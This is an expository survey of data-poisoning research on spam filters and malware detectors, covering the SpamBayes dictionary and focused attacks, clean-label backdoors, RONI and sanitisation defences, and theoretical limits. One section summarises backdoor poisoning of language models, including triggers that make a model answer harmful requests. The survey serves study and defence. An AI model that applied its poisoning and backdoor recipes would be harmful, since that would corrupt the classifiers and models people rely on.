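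Words that the attacker fails to guess become slightly less suspicious, because there are now more spam messages without them. In the worked example, the score of the common word in 500 ham and 50 spam messages would fall from 0.091 to 0.089 if the 101 attack messages left it out. This drop is tiny compared with the rise in the score of a rare word that the attacker guesses correctly, so the attack can succeed even when many guesses are wrong.

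A focused attack is also harder to notice than a dictionary attack. Its messages are about as long as ordinary email, and most of the victim's other mail still arrives normally.

### Attack messages trained as ham

The attacks described so far block legitimate mail. In *Misleading Learners* (2009), Nelson and colleagues added one that gets spam into the inbox. It requires the filter to train on the attacker's messages as ham. Nelson's thesis calls these messages pseudospam. Their headers resemble those of the spammer's later advertisements, but their bodies contain harmless text, such as a newspaper article or a passage from a legitimate email. Some recipients may not bother to mark such a message as spam. If it then goes into the training data as ham, the filter learns to associate the spammer's header with legitimate mail.

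Without an attack, SpamBayes labelled about 10 percent of the target spam as ham or unsure. When pseudospam made up 1 percent of the training set, that figure exceeded 80 percent. Spam from other senders had different headers, so the filter still caught it. Under the taxonomy, this is a targeted integrity attack.

The pseudospam attack depends on a stronger assumption than the others do, because the recipient or the filter has to treat unsolicited mail from a spammer as legitimate. Nelson admitted that the case for this assumption was less compelling. The thesis also reports that when the recipient correctly labelled the pseudospam as spam, the share of ordinary spam that SpamBayes labelled ham or unsure rose to nearly 15 percent as the number of attack messages increased. One likely reason is that the extra spam lowered the scores of the usual spam words, an effect that Graham-Cumming had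 used against a different filter.

### SpamBayes and other filters

All of these experiments tested only SpamBayes. SpamAssassin and another open-source filter, BogoFilter, used nearly the same learning algorithm and differed mainly in how they split messages into tokens. Nelson and colleagues therefore expected the attacks to work on them too, though perhaps not equally well. They had chosen SpamBayes partly because it relied on machine learning alone. SpamAssassin also used other rules, so Barreno thought the overall effect on it might be small. Other filters judged email by the sender's network address, which an attacker can't change by adding words to the body. Only further tests could show whether the 36 percent result holds for filters like these.

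Justin Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 Dalhousie study, told the SpamBayes mailing list about the paper within weeks of its publication. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) found the attack very similar to the Dalhousie one and had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. Even so, Mason thought one of the paper's defences, which rejects training messages that make the filter less accurate, might be worth adopting, and wondered whether limiting the number of tokens learned from each message would help.

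Such a limit would probably rarely affect legitimate mail, since fewer than 1 percent of the ham messages in the TREC collection had more than 5,000 tokens. Nelson cautioned that real messages may be longer, because the collection had lost many of its attachments, and that an attacker could get around a limit by splitting the dictionary across several messages. But splitting it would make the attack more conspicuous. With at most 5,000 words per message, the long Usenet list would need 18 messages instead of one. To include every word 101 times, the attacker would have to send 1,818 messages, raising the contamination share from 1 percent to about 15 percent.

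## Later experiments on spam classifiers and malware detectors

Nelson and colleagues could work out the best attack on SpamBayes by reasoning because the filter scores each word separately. Many later classifiers, such as logistic regression, don't. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability that a message is spam. Training sets all the weights together, so one word in an attack message can change the weights of many others. This makes the most damaging message hard to find by reasoning alone, so researchers began computing it.

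### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Computing the attack involves one optimization problem nested inside another. The attacker chooses messages to make the trained classifier perform as badly as possible on clean data. This requires predicting the result of training, in which the learner selects the classifier that best fits the training data, including the attacker's messages.

A classifier with one feature shows why this matters. Suppose a filter looks only at the percentage of a message's words that are typical of adverts, and blocks messages above a threshold. It trains on ten legitimate messages, with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 percent of such words, and ten spam messages, with 21 to 30 percent. The learner chooses the threshold with the fewest mistakes, so anything between 10 and 21 percent will do. An attacker now adds three identical messages, which the recipients label as spam:

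| Advert words in the three messages | Mistakes if the threshold stays above 10% | Mistakes if it drops just below the three messages | Legitimate messages blocked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 6.5% | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 8.5% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9.5% | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The most extreme messages achieve nothing, because getting three messages wrong is better than getting ten wrong. The attacker does best at 8.5 percent. (At 7.5 percent the two thresholds tie, so the attacker can't rely on the learner choosing the lower one.)

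With dozens of features, nobody can try every position. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, write the problem like this:

choose the poison points to maximise L(clean data, β)

where β minimises L(clean data and poison points, β) + λ‖β‖²

Here β is the list of weights and L is the logistic loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct labels a low probability. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. This penalty ensures that training has exactly one best result, the point where the gradient is zero:

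Σ (predicted probability − label) · features + 2λβ = 0

The sum covers all training points, and each one affects the weights in proportion to its error. A badly misclassified point therefore continues to affect the weights, whereas the threshold learner stopped fitting the messages at 0 percent. Replacing the training step with this equation lets a solver search for the points and the weights at the same time. However, the solver may stop at an attack that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists.

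Costa and colleagues trace this approach to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, who in 2012 attacked support vector machines, another type of linear classifier. They repeatedly calculated how a small move of a poison point would change the error, then moved the point in the most damaging direction. In 2015, Mei and Zhu looked for the smallest change to the training data that would produce a model of the attacker's choice.

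### Computed attacks on spam data

Costa and colleagues tested their attack on eight datasets, including Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers. They trained on 30 percent of the emails, about 1,380, and added poison points equal to 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent of that number. Half the poison points were labeled spam and half ham, and the attacker chose only their features.

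Poisoning at 5 percent, or about 69 data points, reduced accuracy on the Spambase test emails by 26 percentage points, the largest drop at that level in any of the eight datasets. The smallest drops were between 1 and 2 percentage points. Raising the poisoning to 20 percent reduced accuracy on Spambase by less than one further percentage point.

The plateau may mean that the filter was already labelling almost everything ham. Ham makes up 61 percent of Spambase, so a filter that delivered every message would be right 61 percent of the time. With 10 percent or more poison, the filter's labels had almost no correlation with the true ones. The loss on the clean training data kept rising, from about 0.66 to 0.72 per email. A filter that gave every email a 50 percent chance of being spam would have a loss of 0.69.

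The attack can compute points that no real email could produce. Most Spambase features give the percentage of an email's words that match a particular word, and the attack can set each feature anywhere between its lowest and highest values in the training data. It could therefore set many percentages so high that they add up to more than 100. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that some points may be impossible to realise, and note that the best attack in their model is an upper limit on how much real messages could affect the training loss. The 26-point drop wasn't demonstrated with real email, and it isn't a proven worst case because their solver didn't necessarily find the best attack.

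Unlike in a dictionary attack, the attacker also has to know the training data and get half the poison labelled as ham, regardless of what the poison contains.

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, let the attacker only delete or copy existing messages, which avoids creating impossible ones. One of their targets was a Bayesian logistic regression for text-message spam. For each word, this model computes a range of plausible weights with their probabilities, instead of a single weight. The word "send" had an average weight of 0.58, which made it a sign of spam, and a 19 percent probability of having a negative weight. The attacker wanted to raise that probability above 90 percent, so that "send" would count as a sign of a legitimate message.

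The attacker first specifies the desired result of training, in this case the original result with the average weight of "send" reversed. An algorithm then checks whether each training message fits the original or the desired result better. Deleting messages that fit the original better and copying messages that fit the desired one better both move the model towards the desired result. The simplest version ranks the messages once and deletes or copies those at the top of the list.

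The model used 48 words and 979 training messages. The simplest algorithm needed 10 changes to reverse "send", about 1 percent of the training set (the paper gives 0.9 percent). It needed 25 to reverse "your", which was a stronger sign of spam. Two more careful algorithms didn't reach 90 percent for either word, probably because they changed the other weights less.

Ten changes are too few to make "send" more common in legitimate messages than in spam. The word was in 39 of 483 spam messages (8.1 percent) and 12 of 496 legitimate ones (2.4 percent). Even if all ten changes added copies of legitimate messages containing it, the legitimate rate would rise only to 4.3 percent, and a naive Bayes filter would still treat "send" as a sign of spam. In logistic regression, a word's weight measures what it adds to the evidence from the other 47 words, and the sign of that weight is evidently easier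 to reverse.

A spammer can't normally delete messages from someone else's training set, so this attack suits an insider or an intruder better. Carreau and colleagues report that the filter was 86 percent accurate on test messages before the attack, but they don't report its accuracy afterward. Reversing the weight of a word that appears in one message in 20 may not let much spam through.

### Planting features in harmless files

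The closest successors of worm signature learners are malware detectors that classify program files. Security companies train them partly on files from shared platforms, where attackers can submit files but can't choose the labels. NIST's example of clean-label poisoning involves a platform like these.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can poison a malware detector using only correctly labelled harmless files. The attacker picks a few features, gives them particular values in harmless files, and submits the files. A detector trained on them learns that this combination of values, called a trigger, indicates a harmless file. The attacker then gives malware the same values so that the detector classifies it as harmless. The detector still classifies files without the trigger as before, so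 the defender may not notice this kind of attack, called a backdoor.

This would not have worked on Polygraph's Bayes learner, because no added token could lower a worm's score. The later detectors count evidence that a sample is benign as well as evidence that it is malicious.

Severi and colleagues chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to a detector's decision. Their most effective attack on a detector made of decision trees combined influential features with values that gave little indication of whether a file was malicious, so the planted files had little existing evidence to outweigh.

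They trained this detector on 600,000 Windows files, each described by 2,351 features. With 6,000 planted files (1 percent) and a trigger of eight features, it caught less than 3 percent of the marked malware that a clean detector had recognised. Even with only 1,500 planted files, it caught less than 50 percent. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network was harder to fool with a small trigger, but with a trigger of 32 features it caught only about 5 percent of the marked malware.

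These attackers could change any feature. In a real file, most features can't be set directly, and others depend on one another. For example, adding a writable section also increases the total number of sections. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could reliably edit 17 features without breaking the program. An attacker limited to these features needed about 2 percent planted files to match the earlier result at 1 percent. When the attacker was also limited to querying the tree-based detector, the detector still caught 45 percent of the marked malware with 1 percent planted files.

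### Choosing or making the right harmless files

It also matters which harmless files carry the trigger. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, planted triggers in 1 percent of the training files, using either random harmless files or ones that resembled malware. They tested tree-based detectors on an older and a newer dataset, EMBER 2018 and EMBER 2024. The table gives the share of malware that a clean detector caught but the poisoned one missed, for three ways of choosing the trigger's values:

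| Trigger values | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 78% | 98% | 16% | 99% |
| Uninformative values that occur together | 29% | 79% | 11% | 99% |
| Values from typical harmless files | 6% | 43% | 3% | 67% |

An ordinary harmless file already looks harmless, so the detector can classify it correctly without using the trigger. If a harmless file looks like malware, the trigger helps explain its label. Rare values give a strong signal but also make the planted files easier to screen out. The study changed only lists of feature values, not actual programs, so it doesn't show that an attacker could build all these files.

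Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, modified real Windows files to look malicious instead of searching for suitable ones. They added up to 20,000 bytes in places that shouldn't affect how the program runs and used an algorithm to adjust these bytes until the detector gave the file a high malware score. Then they added a 96-byte trigger to a part of the file header that Windows mostly ignores.

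The changes rarely affected the files' labels. The researchers checked 100 files for each of the two ways of adding bytes, and five or more outside antivirus programs flagged only 1 percent of them. The researchers also confirmed that 1,000 files per method still had a valid structure, but they didn't run the files.

They planted 320 files among 32,000, or 1 percent, and averaged the results over five runs. On MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, the trigger alone let 5 percent of marked malware through. Making the planted files look malicious raised this to 73 percent with one method and 65 percent with the other. On a sturdier version of the network, success rose only from 10 to 14 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But with a trigger from an earlier attack, computed to mislead detectors, success on the sturdier network was 65 percent without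 the extra bytes and more than 99 percent with them.

Attempts to reduce a detector's overall accuracy have had less effect. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered malware to look harmless and harmless files to look malicious, then added them to the training data with correct labels. Their larger test used 30,000 training files. At 10 percent contamination, which by their description means a tenth of one class, the detector caught 83.9 percent of malware when trained with the altered harmless files and 86.1 percent when trained with the altered malware, with 1 percent false positives in both cases.

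They conclude that altered harmless files do more damage, but they give no figure for a clean detector in this test, so the total damage is unclear. In a smaller test, a clean detector caught 62.4 percent, and detectors with 10 percent contamination from a single source caught between 59.6 and 63.8 percent, so some poisoned detectors did slightly better than the clean one. The altered files had been made to evade finished detectors, often of a different type from the one being trained, and nobody had optimised them for poisoning.

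### Filters built from language models

Newer spam filters can start from a language model already trained on large amounts of text. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) tested six neural filters, including one based on the language model DistilBERT. They changed characters, words and sentences and also tried AI-generated emails, but all of these were exploratory attacks on filters that had already been trained. They describe earlier spam research as mainly about good word attacks.

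Poisoning experiments on language models used as text classifiers suggest what an attacker might try. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), the attacker inserts trigger phrases into 3 percent of the training examples and changes their labels. To do the same, a spammer would have to fool the initial classifier.

*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes an attack that uses no false labels. The attacker uses a language model to rewrite ordinary texts in a particular style, and the style becomes the trigger. A spammer could use this for a pseudospam attack like the one on SpamBayes, with an unusual writing style in place of the email header. The attack would probably work less well on filters that also check senders and links.

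### Whether the share or the number matters

Most of these experiments report the amount of poison as a share of the training set. If an attack's success depends on that share, a large training set protects a filter well, because an attacker would need a million poisoned messages to make up 1 percent of 100 million. Size gives no such protection if a fixed number of poisoned messages is enough.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested poisoning on language models that generate text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models more data, and planted documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. At every size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents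 made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

In these experiments the models grew along with the data, unlike a filter of fixed size that trains on more mail. Souly and colleagues came closer to that case in another experiment, where they further trained one existing model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, plus poisoned examples that taught it to answer harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

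The SpamBayes formula suggests that this result carries over to some attacks on filters but not others. Suppose ten messages containing an invented word enter the training data as ham. The word's score is then 0.5/(1 + 10), or about 0.05, however much other mail the filter has seen. The number is what matters here, because no clean message contains the word. (One such word would rarely be enough to get an advert delivered, so the attacker would plant several.)

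An attack on words that people already use, by contrast, takes more messages as the training set grows. In the earlier example, a customer's name appeared in 5 of 5,000 ham messages, and 5 spam messages were enough to raise its score to about 0.5. With ten times as much mail and the name equally common, the attacker would need about 50. Similarly, if every message in the one-feature filter's training set appeared twice, the attacker would need five messages instead of three to block a fifth of the legitimate mail.

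A near-constant number of poisoned examples is therefore most likely to suffice for backdoors whose triggers are rare in clean data, and least likely to suffice for attacks on overall accuracy, which Souly and colleagues didn't test. Even a backdoor may fade as a filter retrains on new mail. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the attack.

The malware studies don't show whether an attack on a detector depends on the number of planted files or on their share of the training set. Severi and colleagues varied the share but not the size of the training set, so the number and the share rose together. The same is true of Xin and colleagues' tests on MalConv, where 3,200 planted files worked no better than 320 with one of the two methods. That suggests 320 were enough, but the tests don't show whether they would still be enough among 3 million files. To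 find out, researchers would have to keep the number of planted files fixed while adding clean ones.

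## Defences that screen or reweight the training data

The dictionary and focused attacks worked because SpamBayes trained on every message it received and gave each one equal weight. A defender can test new messages before training and leave out the harmful ones, or keep them all and limit each one's influence.

Barreno and colleagues assumed that attackers know the training algorithm, preferring to overestimate attackers than to underestimate them. Any check on the training data is part of that algorithm. By this standard, a defence has to stop both existing attacks and attacks designed to get around it.

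### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) in the same 2008 paper as their attacks. It estimates how much damage a new message would do and discards the message if the damage is too great:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the mail already collected, with about half of each set being spam.
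2. Train one filter on the 20 messages, and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Compare how many of the 50 validation messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Do this for five random draws and average the results.
5. Discard the new message if it adds more errors than a chosen cut-off allows.

The training sets are small, so a single bad message has a visible effect. A word that occurs in one of ten ham messages and in no spam scores 0.25 under the SpamBayes formula, which counts as evidence of ham. Adding one dictionary message raises the score to 0.48, and SpamBayes then ignores the word. If the word occurred in 500 of 5,000 ham messages instead, one dictionary message would raise its score only from 0.001 to 0.003.

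Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary message, with 15 repetitions of each kind. Every dictionary message caused the filter to recognise at least 6.8 fewer ham messages on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced the number by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between these figures would have caught all the dictionary messages without discarding any ordinary spam.

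The gap between ordinary spam and dictionary messages is narrower than RONI's perfect result suggests. Only about 25 of the 50 validation messages were ham, so an ordinary spam message could reduce the filter's correct ham verdicts by up to 18 percent, compared with at least 27 percent for a dictionary message. Even if RONI wrongly discarded 2.5 percent of ordinary spam, a sample of 120 would contain no such mistakes about one time in 20.

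Losing a little ordinary spam at random does no harm, but RONI might selectively discard spam padded with legitimate words, which looks more like a dictionary message than other spam does. Lowd and Meek found that filters need to retrain on padded spam to recognise it. The 2008 test didn't examine padded spam separately or check whether RONI would discard legitimate mail.

RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. If an attacker poisons the filter against a rival's bid, the damage appears only when the filter classifies that bid or a similar message. The bid hasn't arrived yet, so the validation mail probably contains nothing like it. A backdoor could also escape detection because no validation message contains its trigger.

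The procedure also requires a lot of retraining. Each new message needs five extra training runs and 250 extra classifications, even if the defender reuses the five filters trained without it. For 10,000 messages, that is 50,000 training runs and 2.5 million classifications. SpamBayes can handle this fairly easily because it trains by counting tokens, and a defender who retrains weekly only has to test the new mail. The procedure would be harder to run with a learner that solves an optimization problem in every training run.

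Nelson and colleagues didn't test RONI against an attacker who knew about it. They acknowledged that attackers could adjust their messages to evade checks on size or word distribution, but chose not to pursue "this arms race". An attacker could, for example, split the dictionary across many messages, so that each affects fewer words in the validation mail. The cut-off can't go much below 4.4 without discarding ordinary spam, so attack messages that each do slightly less damage than that could pass.

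### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues' other defence keeps the attack messages and changes how the filter interprets its scores. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham but tends to raise those of spam too. If spam still scores higher than ham, new thresholds could separate the two again.

To find these thresholds, the defender trains SpamBayes on half the training mail and scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, the defender calculates:

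g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + ham scoring above t)

This fraction rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. One version of the defence sets the boundary between ham and unsure where g is 0.05, and the boundary between unsure and spam where g is 0.95. At the upper boundary, 19 spam messages score below the threshold for every ham message that scores above it. The other version uses 0.10 and 0.90, which makes the unsure range narrower.

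In a preliminary test with dictionary attacks, SpamBayes never labelled ham as spam, even when attack messages made up 10 percent of the training mail, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1 percent of the training mail. This was probably because the attack pushed many ham scores close to those of spam, so the upper threshold had to rise above most spam scores to protect the ham.

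The success of this defence depends on the attacker's goal. It stops an attacker who wants legitimate mail to go to the spam folder. But if the email program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, nearly all spam now reaches the user, so a spammer could use the dictionary attack to get spam delivered. New thresholds are also unlikely to help against a focused attack, because the attack raises the target's score relative to other mail, which changes the ranking the defence relies on.

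### Voting among models from different hours

Some network detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. If the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed a way to remove such attacks from the training data, based on the observation that a given attack usually appears only for a short time.

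They recorded 500 hours of traffic to three servers, about four million packets. They divided the first 300 hours into 100 three-hour slices and trained a separate model on each. Every model then classified each packet from the next 100 hours as normal or abnormal. They removed the packets that too many models classified as abnormal and trained the final detector on the rest. If an attack occurred in only a few slices, the models trained on those slices would classify it as normal, but the other models would classify it as abnormal.

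The detectors were tested on the last 100 hours of traffic. Anagram, a detector that looks for unfamiliar byte strings, caught none of the attack packets when trained on the uncleaned traffic. Removing known attacks from the training data with the rules of Snort, an existing intrusion detector, raised the detection rate to 17 to 20 percent. After the voting, Anagram caught all the attack packets, with false positive rates of 0.10 to 0.34 percent. On the busiest server, it still raised about 775 false alarms for 99 attack packets. Payl, a detector that compares byte frequencies, caught 61 to 87 percent of the attack packets after the voting, with false positive rates of 2.4 to 10.4 percent.

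These attacks were already in the recorded traffic, and nobody had planted them to defeat the voting. Cretu and colleagues then simulated an attacker who was trying to defeat it by putting the same attack packet into every slice and into the traffic used to train the final detector. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 percent to between 29 and 38 percent.

In this test, a packet stayed in the training data if no more than 35 percent of the votes were to label it abnormal. With equal votes, the attacker would need the packet in about 65 of the 100 slices. That is very little traffic, but the attacker would have to send it over a long period. A spammer who sends attack messages every week would already meet the same condition.

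To counter persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues had the servers share models of the traffic they had rejected. A packet that looks normal at a poisoned server may match traffic that another server has rejected. In tests where one of the three servers was poisoned, this restored detection to 100 percent. One method of combining the models took less than half a minute but raised the false positive rate to about double or more. A more careful method avoided the extra false positives but took 11 to 33 minutes.

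An attacker who knew of this arrangement would have to poison several sites at once. Cretu and colleagues argued that this would take considerable resources, but they tested only cases where the other two sites were clean. They also noted that a dishonest participant could share a model that classified legitimate traffic as abnormal, and left that problem for later work.

Disguising each copy of a worm differently (polymorphism) helps it evade signatures, but it made the poison less effective because this kind of poisoning depends on repetition. When Cretu and colleagues planted 20 differently disguised samples of malicious code in each slice, every model still flagged the 100 other samples they had put in the traffic for the final detector.

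### Limiting the influence of outliers

Another approach is to train on all the data with a method that limits the influence of extreme values. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) applied this to a detector that monitored traffic volumes across a large network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data. It treated these patterns as normal and flagged traffic that departed from them.

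An attacker who plans to flood part of the network can first add varying amounts of extra traffic there. PCA then treats this variation as one of the normal patterns, so the later flood stands out less. Counting more patterns as normal did not solve the problem, so the researchers replaced PCA with a method from robust statistics.

Suppose five measurements of traffic on a link are 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, and an attacker adds a sixth of 200. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, rises from 1.4 to 37. The median distance from the median, a robust measure, rises only from 1 to 1.5. PCA finds the directions in which the data has the largest standard deviation, so a few large values can change those directions.

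The robust detector withstood the poisoning and had a significantly lower false positive rate under attack than the original. However, poison that distorts PCA may not be the best poison against the detector that replaced it. An attacker who knew about the replacement might do better with many moderate values than with a few extreme ones.

In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (2011), Biggio, Corona and colleagues proposed protecting spam filters by training many classifiers on random samples of the training data and combining their decisions. This technique, called bagging, draws each sample with replacement, so some messages appear several times and others not at all. In the variant they favoured, the most unusual messages are less likely to be selected. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and on a detector of attacks on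 websites, and called their preliminary results "very promising".

The lower chance of selection seems essential against a dictionary attack. A sample as large as the training set, drawn with replacement, omits any particular message about 37 percent of the time, which helps if only one message is harmful. But if 101 of 10,101 messages are poisoned, each sample contains an average of 101 of them, so combining the classifiers changes little.

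If weighting made attack messages a tenth as likely to be selected, each sample would still contain about ten of them, enough to raise the score of the customer's name in the earlier example from 0.08 to about 0.66. The weighting would have to be stronger than this, and it only works if the attack messages look unusual.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested what happens when the attacker makes sure that the poison doesn't look unusual. They attacked a linear spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron collection, each described by its counts of 5,116 words. The defender used one of five filters to discard the most anomalous 5 percent of each class before training:

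| What the filter measures | How the poison passes |
|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the message's class | The attacker keeps it within the permitted distance |
| The same distance, but only along the line between the two class centres | The attacker keeps it within the permitted distance |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest message | Other poison is nearby |
| Distance from the main patterns in the data | Clustered poison helps to form a pattern |
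| How badly a classifier trained on all the data fits the message | The poisoned classifier fits the poison well |

The one-feature filter in the previous section shows how clustering works. Its legitimate messages had up to 10 percent advert words and its spam had 21 to 30 percent, and the attacker added three identical spam messages with 8.5 percent. If the defender measures the distance from each spam message to its second-nearest spam message, the planted messages look the most normal, because each has two exact copies and therefore a distance of zero. The genuine spam messages have distances of 1 or 2 percentage points.

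A filter that screens out messages far from the class average would catch this attack. With the poison included, spam averages 21.6 percent advert words. The planted messages are 13.1 points from that average, while no genuine spam is more than 8.4 points away. To be no farther from the average than the most extreme genuine spam, the poison would need at least 17 percent advert words. The learner could then set its threshold between 10 and 17 percent and classify everything correctly, so the attack would fail.

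In the Enron data, an attacker can stay within the permitted distance and still do damage. The centre of a class barely moves when only 3 percent of the data is poison, so the attacker can calculate the permitted region in advance and search inside it for the most harmful points. The same kind of attack barely affected a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Koh and colleagues suspected that the Enron data is easier to attack because it has many features and its classes are harder to separate.

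The attacker can cluster the poison without weakening the attack. For the type of classifier in this test, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points, one in each class, can have the same effect as any larger set of poison, provided the permitted regions stay fixed and have no gaps or indentations. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the attacker can add small random differences.

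The classifier misclassified 2.9 percent of test emails when trained on clean data. With 3 percent poison, or about 124 emails, the three attacks raised this to at least 18.3, 22.5 and 23.7 percent, whichever filter the defender used. The filters removed about 213 emails in total, more than the attacker planted. The two stronger attacks first chose a bad classifier and then searched for emails that would make training produce it. This let the attacker choose poison that the bad classifier would fit well, which defeated the last filter in the table. When Koh and colleagues left this step out of one attack, that filter kept the error rate to 10 percent.

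None of the earlier attacks tested got past the filters, so a defender who had tried only those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

However, these attackers had advantages that a spammer would lack. They knew the clean training data, the test emails and the training procedure. They also chose the labels of the poison, whereas a delusive spammer couldn't use any poison that needs a ham label. The poison emails only had to be lists of whole-number word counts, so they didn't have to make sense to a reader.

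The attacker's knowledge of the training procedure mattered for one filter, the one that discards badly fitted messages. That filter reduced the damage significantly when the defender trained with a different loss function from the one the attacker assumed, or went through the data only once. The other four filters gave little protection even then. Stronger regularization made the classifier more vulnerable when the defender used the filter based on class centres, even though it penalises large weights and so should limit the influence of any one message.

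The filter based on the main patterns in the data uses the same idea as *Antidote*, but finds the patterns with an ordinary calculation instead of a robust one. Its failure therefore doesn't show that *Antidote*'s robust detector would fail. Koh and colleagues did not attack RONI either. They classed it with defences that rely on trusted data, and considered it an open question whether a small amount of such data is enough.

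### Starting from a few verified examples

Later defences, mostly for image classifiers, have tried to reduce the amount of trusted data they need. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, note that many existing methods need between 100 and 10,000 examples verified as clean. Verification is expensive and unreliable. They cite a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels. A single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one defence perform worse than random selection. RONI could have a similar weakness if the mail it samples from already contains attack messages.

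SAGE uses a much smaller verified set that includes known poison. In the main experiments it contained 22 images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. A neural network trained on separate images measures how similar each remaining training image is to these 22. SAGE then calculates:

estimated chance of poison = Σ exp(τ·similarity)·g / Σ exp(τ·similarity)

Both sums cover the 22 verified images, two of which are poisoned. g is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, and a larger τ gives more weight to the closest matches. SAGE discards an image if the result is at least 0.5. If an image is equally similar to all 22, the result is 2/22, or 0.09. If τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to each poisoned image and 0.5 to each clean one, the result is 0.67, so SAGE discards it.

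Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. They used three attacks, each at three strengths, that tried to get one particular image misclassified. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average. It removed less than 2 percent of the training set, although 35 to 51 percent of the removed images were clean. The attacks succeeded in 15 to 100 percent of trials without a defence and in at most 5 percent with SAGE.

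Defences varied widely in how much clean data they lost. SAGE and an earlier method, EPIC, which discards isolated examples during training, both reduced one attack's success rate to 5 percent, but SAGE removed about 900 images and EPIC about 20,000. SAGE did less well against backdoors, which still worked on 13 to 46 percent of test images, compared with 90 to 94 percent without a defence. Another method, FLARE, reduced the backdoor success rate to 10 percent or less, but the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95 percent to between 46 and 55 percent.

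Han and colleagues discussed attackers who know about SAGE but didn't test SAGE against any. They argued that such an attacker couldn't predict which examples the defender would verify, but could make the poisoned images less similar to one another, though this would probably weaken the attack. They also didn't test what happens if a poisoned image gets into the verified clean set, and they noted that SAGE would need separate evaluation on data other than images.

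If the method worked on email, it could cover a gap in RONI. Focused attack messages resemble one another even when they don't harm the validation mail, so one confirmed example could help a defender find the rest. The attacker could respond by dividing the target's words among different messages. With half of the words in each message, the attacker would need twice as many messages to include every word as often as before.

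## What has been proved about learning from contaminated data

Experiments on a defence cover only the attacks that researchers tried, while a proof can cover every attack, or even every learner, if its assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions fit spam filters and worm detectors much better than others.

### A limit that applies to every learner

*Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) considers a learner that requests samples of two classes, such as spam and ham. An attacker answers each request with probability β and can supply anything, including a legitimate message as an example of spam. The attacker knows how the learner works and has unlimited computing power. For almost any type of classifier, no learner can then guarantee an error rate below β/(1 − β) on both classes, however many samples it collects.

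The proof uses two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose β is 1 percent and each pool holds 10,000 messages. A shop sends vouchers and receipts, and the learner has to find out which of the two is spam:

| Part of the training data | If vouchers are spam | If receipts are spam |
|---|---|---|
| Spam pool, genuine | 9,800 other spam messages, 100 vouchers | 9,800 other spam messages, 100 receipts |
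| Spam pool, from the attacker | 100 receipts | 100 vouchers |
| Ham pool, genuine | 9,800 other ham messages, 100 receipts | 9,800 other ham messages, 100 vouchers |
| Ham pool, from the attacker | 100 vouchers | 100 receipts |

The pools are the same in both columns, so the learner produces the same classifier. If it blocks vouchers and delivers receipts, it makes no mistakes in one situation. In the other, it gets 100 of every 9,900 spam messages wrong, or 1.01 percent, and the same share of ham. If it blocks both or neither, it also gets 1.01 percent of one class wrong.

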